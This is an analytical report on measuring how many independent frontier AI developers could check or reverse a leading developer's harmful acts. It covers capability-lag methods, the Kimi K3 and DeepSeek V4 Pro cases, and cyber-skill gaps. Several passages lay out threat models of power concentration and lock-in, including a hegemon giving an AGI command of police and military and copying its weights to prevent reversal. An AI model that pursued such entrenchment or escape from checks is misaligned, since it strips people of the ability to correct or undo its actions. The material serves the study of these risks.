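# Counting independent frontier AI developers to judge whether one actor could escape all checks

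## What the count is meant to show

A frontier AI developer is an organisation whose best model is within a stated margin of the most capable one. Most are private companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation.

The number of independent frontier AI developers is a rough measure of how much effective opposition the leading developer would meet if it did something harmful. If several independent organisations have AI close to the best, the others may be able to stop a harmful act by one of them or reverse it later, but possibly nobody can if only one organisation has such AI.

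### Models, compute and weights

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and running many copies at once takes far more hardware than running one.

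Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, divides a developer's compute among training (in several stages), evaluation, experiments, inference for the company's own use, and inference for customers. This split matters for judging a lead because a developer that moves compute from its customers to its own coding and research agents may be speeding up work on its next model even while its public products do not improve.

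Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind of calculation that suits AI. A chip with twice that peak speed counts as two. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, so two fleets with the same total can still differ in memory, in the network between the chips and in how busy their owners keep them.

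A developer with closed weights keeps them on servers it controls and sells access, which it can withdraw. If it releases the weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open models are widely used. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts Chinese open-weight models at about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. But downloading a model does not give someone the means to build its successor, and running it at scale still takes compute.

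### Checking a move and undoing it

Checking an actor's move means stopping, limiting or countering it while it is under way, and undoing it means reversing it afterwards. An arrangement is reversible if people or organisations other than those who made it can still undo it. The makers' own ability to undo it does not count, because if a ruler could step down but never will, everyone else is as stuck as if the ruler could not.

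*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates both ideas with an invented case. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under one classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2032 Apex wants to merge with another company, Paradox AI, which would give the pair 60 percent of the compute behind American AI systems. The president proposes to block the merger, but the council's models forecast that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated,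 and the companies' executives could dictate terms to those countries if they needed to.

The president's proposal is an attempted check, and it fails because the advice comes from systems that run on Apex's technology. Undoing the merger later would take someone with comparable AI and an independent view of events. Such actors existed in 2029, but by 2035 the domestic ones are inside the same council and the foreign ones have fallen behind. In this story, the American rivals are merged by their own government without ever losing the technical race. Anyone who looked only at model quality could have kept counting Apex and Paradox as two strong developers until quite late.

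In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as an order that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse. They describe "entrenched superiority" as one way power could become permanent. Rival countries or companies have often brought down leaders, but a self-reinforcing AI lead could put an end to such challenges. A count of developers is mainly relevant to this mechanism. Other mechanisms on their list can operate inside one country however many rivals exist outside it. For example, a leader might no longer need the support of generals and officials because AI does their work.

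### Decisive advantage and lock-in

The worry that one actor could escape all checks is older than today's AI companies. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic. Bostrom thought singletons could be good or bad, and saw real advantages in a good one. A bad one is dangerous because it removes the checks that depend on there being someone outside. When a single state goes wrong today, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and happier societies elsewhere may inspire reform. Bostrom also wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could become a singleton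 by using its superior technology to keep others from catching up.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls that lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the book's definition of the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The term describes a capacity, so an actor can have the advantage and choose not to use it.

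KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened an online reading group discussion of how large such a lead would have to be. One participant discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The participant thought this too demanding, since overpowering the main armies might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He argued that states would be more likely to confiscate the assets of a firm that grew that rich than the firm would be to start plundering theirs. But he accepted that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

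Starting sizes are larger now. Segal puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, so a leading developer would need to grow by a smaller multiple than the one the group discussed. Christiano's point about speed still holds, so a count of rivals means little without knowing how much time separates them from the leader.

A decisive advantage might still be temporary, as past empires were. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that it could last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. By their definition, a feature of society locks in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the mechanism for lock-in using the example of a global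 hegemon that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The hegemon trains an AGI to enforce the constitution. It gives the AGI command of the police and the military, or builds police and military AI that obeys the constitution directly. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. It also reloads the original from time to time to test whether the working systems have drifted from their purpose as they learn and change.

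Each step removes something that used to weaken regimes. Rulers died, successors had other values, and institutions gradually drifted from their original purpose. Only disruption from outside remains, and a hegemon has no outsiders strong enough to cause it. Independent developers matter to the lock-in argument because they, or the states behind them, could be those outsiders. How far the argument holds depends on whether developers can make AI keep a fixed goal over very long periods, which nobody has had the chance to test.

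### Five links from a head count to reversibility

Getting from "there are four other developers" to "someone could still stop or undo this" takes five assumptions about the rivals.

| Link | What must be true of a rival | What speaks to it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Its AI is good enough to counter what the leader's AI can do | Benchmark scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale |
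| Separateness | It can keep working, and oppose the leader, without the consent of the leader or the leader's backers | Ownership, funding, cloud contracts, suppliers, governments in common |
| Time | It can respond before the leader's move becomes permanent | The gap between leader and follower in months |
| Compute | It has the chips to run its AI at the scale a response needs | H100-equivalents, and each developer's share of the total |
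| Willingness | It chooses to act | Incentives, law and past conduct; no count helps |

A count of developers gives partial evidence about capability, separateness, time and compute if it excludes dependent firms and is reported with compute figures and how far the developers are behind the leader. The evidence is partial because, for example, benchmarks measure how well a model does on tests, and these may not cover the abilities that matter in a confrontation.

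Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds for a given rival with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. All five then hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, about 33 percent, so one rival is poor protection. With four such rivals that fail independently, the chance that at least one can and will act is 1 − 0.67⁴, or about 80 percent. But if all four answer to one government, or rent their chips from one supplier, they may well fail together, and in the worst case the chance falls back to 33 percent. The same count of four rivals can therefore give more than double the protection of one rival or no more than one would, depending on whether they fail independently.

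A low count is a warning because it means that few or no outside developers could oppose the leader. It does not prove that the leader is beyond control, since courts, governments, customers and its own staff can check a company that has no technical equal, and its lead can shrink. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) separates capabilities by whether developers on modest, fixed budgets eventually catch up. If they do, even a developer that outspends its competitors by orders of magnitude has only a temporary advantage, because better hardware and algorithms help the competitors too. The gap can last when each further gain in performance keeps its value. The research organisation RAND has modelled when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival.

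A low count is stronger evidence of danger than a high count is of safety. Rivals that could check the leader may choose to stay out or side with it. Having many developers also doesn't protect against a small group seizing power inside one of them. Lock-in can also happen without a hegemon. Forethought points out that a single country could use AGI to entrench its own regime and then hold a stable share of world power, and that several such blocs could coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. The count would then be well above one, but nobody outside a bloc could undo anything done within it.

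The count can also go out of date quickly. Stead and Hobbs distinguish three kinds of lead, which build up gradually, open rapidly when AI starts to improve AI, or appear at once when someone hacks the systems or takes control of them by force or by policy. Public data would probably miss the start of a rapid lead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that real-time indicators of rapid capability gains are lacking, and that much of the most informative data, such as the share of code and experiment designs that AI agents produce, is private to the leading companies.

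### No standard index

Nobody publishes a standard index of independent frontier developers. The nearest proposal is *The AI Power Disparity Index*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which notes that no aggregate index tracks shifts in AI-related power. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, it treats power as a relation between two actors, A and B. Six entries describe each relation: A's resources, the means A has of using them, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect, how much A can change the probability of each response, the costs to A, and the costs to B. A panel of experts would choose the indicators over repeated rounds of questions. The paper describes the concept but gives no values.

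As it stands, the proposal would not settle how many developers could oppose the leader. Its four starting groups are academia, civil society, government and the technology sector. A world with one frontier developer could therefore look much the same as a world with six, unless the final design splits up the technology sector, which the paper allows for. The paper's caution about single numbers does apply here. Different dimensions of power may not be measurable on a common scale, and a score that adds them up can hide the one that matters, which is a good reason to report the five links separately and not average them.

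Other published figures resemble a count of developers. They are based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all actors' squared shares. One divided by that sum gives the effective number, which is how many actors with equal shares would produce the same concentration. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports an effective number of about 27.6 for AI models, but it measures shares of business relationships and notes that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. *Artificial Intelligence* reports an index of around 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. This is equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. The same kind of data grouped by country gives an index of about 5,539 for 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, but it covers only 23 models released through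 July.

Depending on the measure, the same part of the industry contains 28 actors, 20, or not quite two. The sample behind the last two figures included 164 "frontier" models in 2025 alone, a far looser definition than one limited to developers that could act as a check on the leader. These measures are also based on business ties and numbers of models, so they would barely change if one developer had a single model far ahead of everyone else's.

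## Measuring the leader's lead in months

A rival can stop or undo a harmful act only if it responds in time, so the most useful measure of a lead is how long the rival needs to close it. Converting test results from percentages of tasks solved into months requires a common scale for all models, a rule for what counts as catching up, and a choice of dates. For one Chinese model in July 2026, different defensible choices gave gaps from about one month to eleven.

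### From test scores to a capability scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years as models approach full marks. As a result, models from different years have often been tested on quite different benchmarks. Item response theory, which statisticians developed for educational testing, deals with the same problem for students who sit different exams.

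The research group Epoch AI uses this theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the original method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current version. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty D and its slope α. The score to expect from a given model on a given benchmark is:

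expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at separating two models near its difficulty, while WeirdML stays informative over a wider range.

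Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a fitting program searches for the values that together best predict the known scores. If some models took both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Enough of these overlaps tie all the tests to one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which also gives each model a 90 percent interval. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the test results.

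The units are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying both by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, as with chess ratings, a comparison Epoch itself makes.

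Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores models on four abilities instead of one. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well, but a rival that matches the leader on the general index may trail it in the skill a confrontation depends on.

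### From points to months

The quickest way to convert a gap in points into time is to divide it by the rate at which the best models improve. Ho and colleagues found that this rate was about 0.55 units a year on the original paper's scale (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, lay within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months at that rate. In ECI points, the same rate is roughly 13 a year, or a little over one a month.

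Because the frontier may not move steadily, most analysts work from release dates. The threshold-crossing method picks a benchmark score and measures the time between the first leading model to reach it and the first following model to do so. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates the method with OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025. R1 passed some of the same score levels as o1-preview on various benchmarks, which makes a gap of 4.3 months.

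A follower's model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier leading model, so an analyst can compare it with the leading models just below and just above it and report the two time gaps as a range. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a trend line through each group's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. Trend lines remove some of the luck of release timing, since models come out weeks or months apart, but they also hide a real break in the trend until several more models have confirmed it.

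A lead in months can mean either of two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on chips, talent and the speed of future research.

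The backward-looking gap doesn't register a sudden jump by the leader, which is a serious weakness when judging whether one developer could act alone. Suppose a follower's best model scores 150, the leader's scores 158, and the leader passed 150 six months ago. If the leader releases a model tomorrow that scores 175, the backward-looking gap will be six months and a day. But at 13 points a year, the follower's expected time to match the leader's best model will have risen from about seven months to nearly two years. A jump like this could leave the leader without a rival, so a published lag in months should always come with the gap in points.

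A forward-looking gap can sometimes be measured after the fact. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI found no Chinese model that had passed it in data running to December 2025. In Epoch's May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2 against o3's 147.3. Chinese developers therefore took between 8 and 9.5 months to pass o3, if so narrow a margin counts as passing.

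### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it planned to release later that month. K3 beat the best American models in front-end coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with the estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead that had reassured American AI leaders and policymakers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the analyst scaling01, calculated the gap in several ways, using the ECI and the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

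| Scale | Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Backward, between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Backward, between trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI | Backward, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI | Backward, between trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI | Forward to Claude Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
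| ECI | Forward to Claude Mythos Preview, on the trend of all leading Chinese models | 11 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, 161 days (5.3 months) before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) before K3. These two intervals bracket the gap. K3 scored very close to GPT-5.3 Codex, so interpolating between the two models puts the gap near the upper end, 5.3 months.

The choice of tests accounts for the largest difference among the backward-looking figures. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58 percent of the weight of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI estimate included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose favored K3 even more than the Artificial Analysis index did. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable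 5 on 12, but the list had no cyber or long-context tests and little demanding mathematics. scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. That preference seems right for judging whether a developer could oppose the leader.

On both scales, the trend lines give a longer gap than the neighbouring models do, probably because K3 was better than expected from earlier Chinese releases. K3 may have been the start of faster progress or a single good model, and only later releases could show which.

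The forward-looking figures are larger because they measure the time needed to match a more capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of users on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 put its ECI at about 161, against 155.5 for K3. The backward-looking figures leave out Mythos Preview because K3 was well below its level. Moonshot's trend reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, and the trend for all leading Chinese models reaches it on 7 March 2027, with a 90 percent band from late December to mid-June. Those dates are 8.6 and 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, and 5.3 and 7.7 months after the release of K3. The longer figures estimate how long American developers would have had this level of capability without a Chinese equal. A rival government in July would have been more interested in the shorter figures, which estimate the remaining wait.

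All the ECI rows also depend on K3's score, which is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's scores from May, the low end is just above GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the high end is about level with GPT-5.5, released in late April 2026. The backward-looking gap could therefore be anything from seven months to under three, even before any disagreement about method. Before Epoch had any results for K3, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to estimate an ECI of 158.3, nearly three points higher than the later calculation.

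Kimi K3 looked weaker in government tests of a single skill, cyberattack, than on either index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models got to 28.5. The institutes did not give K3's lag in months, and its overall cyber score rests on the browser test alone.

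### The lag of open-weight and Chinese models

Most published lags are between open-weight and closed models, or between China and the United States. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best model overall on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because the open model only has to come out ahead in 5 percent of the simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

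Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. It scored 151.6, a level the frontier passed on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. If no better open model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have grown to 6.3 months just because time had passed.

The gap over the same period averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months is therefore the better figure for judging whether a follower has matched the leader's earlier capabilities, and future catch-up may well take longer. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months and about 7 points.

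*How far behind are open models?* applied threshold crossing to 17 benchmarks and about 110 pairs of crossings, with levels mostly 5 percentage points apart. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions. The gap on both sets was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out, and has grown since. The most likely reason for the smaller gap on public benchmarks is that developers of open models train towards public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Developers can also guess the general style of private tests and probably train towards it to a lesser degree, so the lag on real work may be even longer.

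Some features of the study push its figures up. It counts a new open model at every level that model is the first open one to pass, including levels that closed models passed long before. A new DeepSeek model could add one crossing with a five-month gap and another with a gap of eight or nine. Testers often run open models on outside companies' servers to protect private questions, and faulty set-ups there can lower the open models' scores. OpenAI has had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which may have helped its models reach some levels early. Claude Opus 4.7 also decided which crossings to accept when important models were missing from a benchmark, though the researchers sometimes overruled it. These problems could account for part of the difference between 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months, but the consistency of the two trends suggests that at least some of it is real.

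Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and US models on every day since 2023 for which it had both, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Every model that set a record on the index over the whole period came from the United States. The average is a reasonable starting point for estimating a future gap, but the data end in December 2025, and the range shows how much one release can change the gap.

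### CAISI's eight months and its critics

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results put it close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it independently and found it comparable to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Like the ECI, CAISI uses item response theory, but it fits individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope, so the chance of success depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. It gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

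The weak point is that most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on four of the others, and trailed by only one point on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and five on SWE-Bench Verified. On the remaining three, it fell 14 to 17 points behind. One was a set of hacking challenges, for which CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks. Another was PortBench, a private test that CAISI built and had not yet described in full. The third was the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, which was the only abstract reasoning test and carried a fifth of the weight. Readers of *How far behind are open models?* also questioned how CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results fit with others, since CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 63 percent and the official score was about 69. One of the researchers answered that CAISI's results were not ideal for the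 study because the settings differed.

CAISI's choices are defensible. It committed to its tests before it saw the results, and if a developer has trained towards public tests, we would expect a gap to appear on private ones. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. Eight months is therefore believable for V4 Pro, but another evaluator with an equally sensible mix of domains could have reached a noticeably different number.

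CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, was similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. V4 Pro's lag was eight months, but some of the improvement may come from a change in the tests, since CAISI's list of domains for GLM-5.2 no longer included abstract reasoning. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which is only 3.4 months older. As with K3, that index gave the shorter lag.

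### The lag in cyber skills

Cyber skills deserve a separate measure because a leader could use them to disable its rivals' systems, and the rivals would need them to defend themselves. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test from the first half of 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to problems for people with ten years' experience, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and that was later used for K3, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

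The longer attack is closer to what a real operation needs, since a model has to plan and keep going over many steps. But the institute treats it as weaker evidence because it was tried on only a few simulated networks, where a model may stall because it lacks persistence rather than cyber skill. The institute also warned that the narrower lag did not show that open models would soon match the large jumps it saw from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

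In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. This may mean that the lag had started to widen again after the April jumps, but it could also be because the index includes many cyber tests that the general ECI leaves out. Epoch reported in the same month that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer half a year behind the leader may therefore still be able to do serious damage to it.

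The newest figure for China comes from a press article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which warned in late November 2026 of a lag of up to nine months. The article links the lag to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Nine months is an upper limit for what may happen, so it does not contradict the averages of six or seven months. Epoch's October estimate of the cyber lag appears to be the most recent one based on a measurement.

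### The lead over the nearest rival

None of these comparisons measures the leader's lead over the next-best company, which matters more for a count of developers. An American company could be far ahead of all other American companies while the average gap between the United States and China stayed the same. Epoch's scores from late May 2026 allow a rough calculation of the leader's lead. The table lists the highest-scoring model from each of five developers and, for each follower, the time since another developer first reached its score.

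| Developer | Best model | ECI | First matched or beaten by | Months behind on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | None | Leader |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 6.3 |

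The three companies closest behind OpenAI are within a month of each other, and their uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the order among them means little. Moonshot is clearly further back. Epoch's data had no score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. If scaling01's estimate of 161 is about right, that one model would make Anthropic the leader on that date, with OpenAI 1.7 months behind.

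### Release dates, near-perfect scores and shifting scales

Outsiders usually have only release dates, but a developer can use a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. Measuring from that date would lengthen the forward-looking gaps in the K3 case from 8.6 and 11 months to about 10 and 12.4 months. The follower may also have unreleased models, which would offset part of the delay. scaling01 expects American companies' longer safety testing to add about a month to their real lead, and Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. The date of internal access is the right one for a warning about a developer acting alone, because the developer can start using the model that day.

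Near-perfect scores understate the gap between models. In CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96.4 and 100, but on PortBench they scored 42 and 78. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which is more than the difference between the models on those tests.

The same problem makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the best Chinese models had come within about 3 percent of their American rivals, the smallest difference on record. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50 to 53 percent takes about 0.6 ECI points, or two weeks at the frontier's usual speed, while a rise from 95 to 98 percent takes 4.5 points, or about four months. So a 3 percent gap could mean near-equality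 or a substantial lead, depending on how hard the tests were.

A model's ECI score can also change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together whenever new results arrive. In the data that ran to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. By May 2026 the scores were 150.9 and 146.5. Neither model had changed, but the gap between them had fallen from 8.3 points to 4.5, or from more than seven months to about four. New test results for the two models may explain some of that, but anyone who compared a December lag with a May lag would have wrongly inferred rapid catching up. The rise Epoch reports in the open-weight lag, from three months to four, is therefore too small to count as evidence of a trend.

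A shift of less than half a point would have been enough to change the K3 calculation. In Epoch's May scores, GPT-5.3 Codex had 155.9, slightly above the 155.5 that scaling01 later calculated for K3. Those numbers place K3 between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which changes the estimated range for the leader's lead from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.3–7.1 months.

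## Drawing the line and counting who is inside

Counting developers from a list of lags requires a cutoff for how large a lag can be, and the choice of cutoff alone can change the count more than fourfold. On Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, two developers were within three months of the frontier, six within six months and nine within nine months, including the leader each time.

### Four possible rules

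Legislators have drawn the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

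Neither threshold separates strong developers from weak ones very well. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. That puts Grok 4 over the Californian threshold and GPT-5 under it, although GPT-5 scores about three points higher on the ECI. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is over the European threshold, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, while DeepSeek V4 Pro is 3 percent under it, although it scores more than five points higher than Qwen3-Max. Epoch calls its estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative and has none for GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5.

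A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Training the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so a developer that had built nothing better since would still meet the European threshold despite being some 36 points behind the leader. Compute thresholds are a poor way to count rivals, though they suit a legal duty because a developer knows its training compute before anyone has tested the model.

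Another rule would count only developers that have held first place in the past year. On 1 September 2026 that gives three: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Google's best model. It would also have left out Anthropic from September 2025 to June 2026, when the company was never much more than five months behind.

Tiny differences in score can decide which developers have led. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Epoch had ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's own review of leads through June 2026 put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, while its September table puts Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. On the review's scores, Anthropic had not led at all in the past year, and the count of developers that had led was two.

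A rule based on a minimum amount of compute would include companies that have plenty of chips but no competitive model. Nvidia makes the chips, but its best model on the September list, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 143.1, a level Google had passed 14 months before that model's release. A high minimum would also exclude real rivals. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American compute advantage over China at about tenfold and the resulting capability lead at about seven months. If those figures are right, a developer can have far fewer chips than the leader and still be less than a year behind. Compute matters for running a model at scale, so it works better as a second test for developers that have already passed a capability test.

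A maximum lag behind the leader fits the purpose of the count most closely, because a rival can act as a check only if it is good enough soon enough. However, this criterion excludes a strong developer that is between releases, and it doesn't account for chips.

### A worked example from May 2026

According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 6 ECI points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate since then has been 14 points a year. At that rate, three months of progress equals 3.5 points, six months 7 and nine months 10.5. The table applies these conversions to seven developers' models, using Epoch's scores from late May.

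| Developer and model | ECI | 90 percent interval | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | 0 | 0 |
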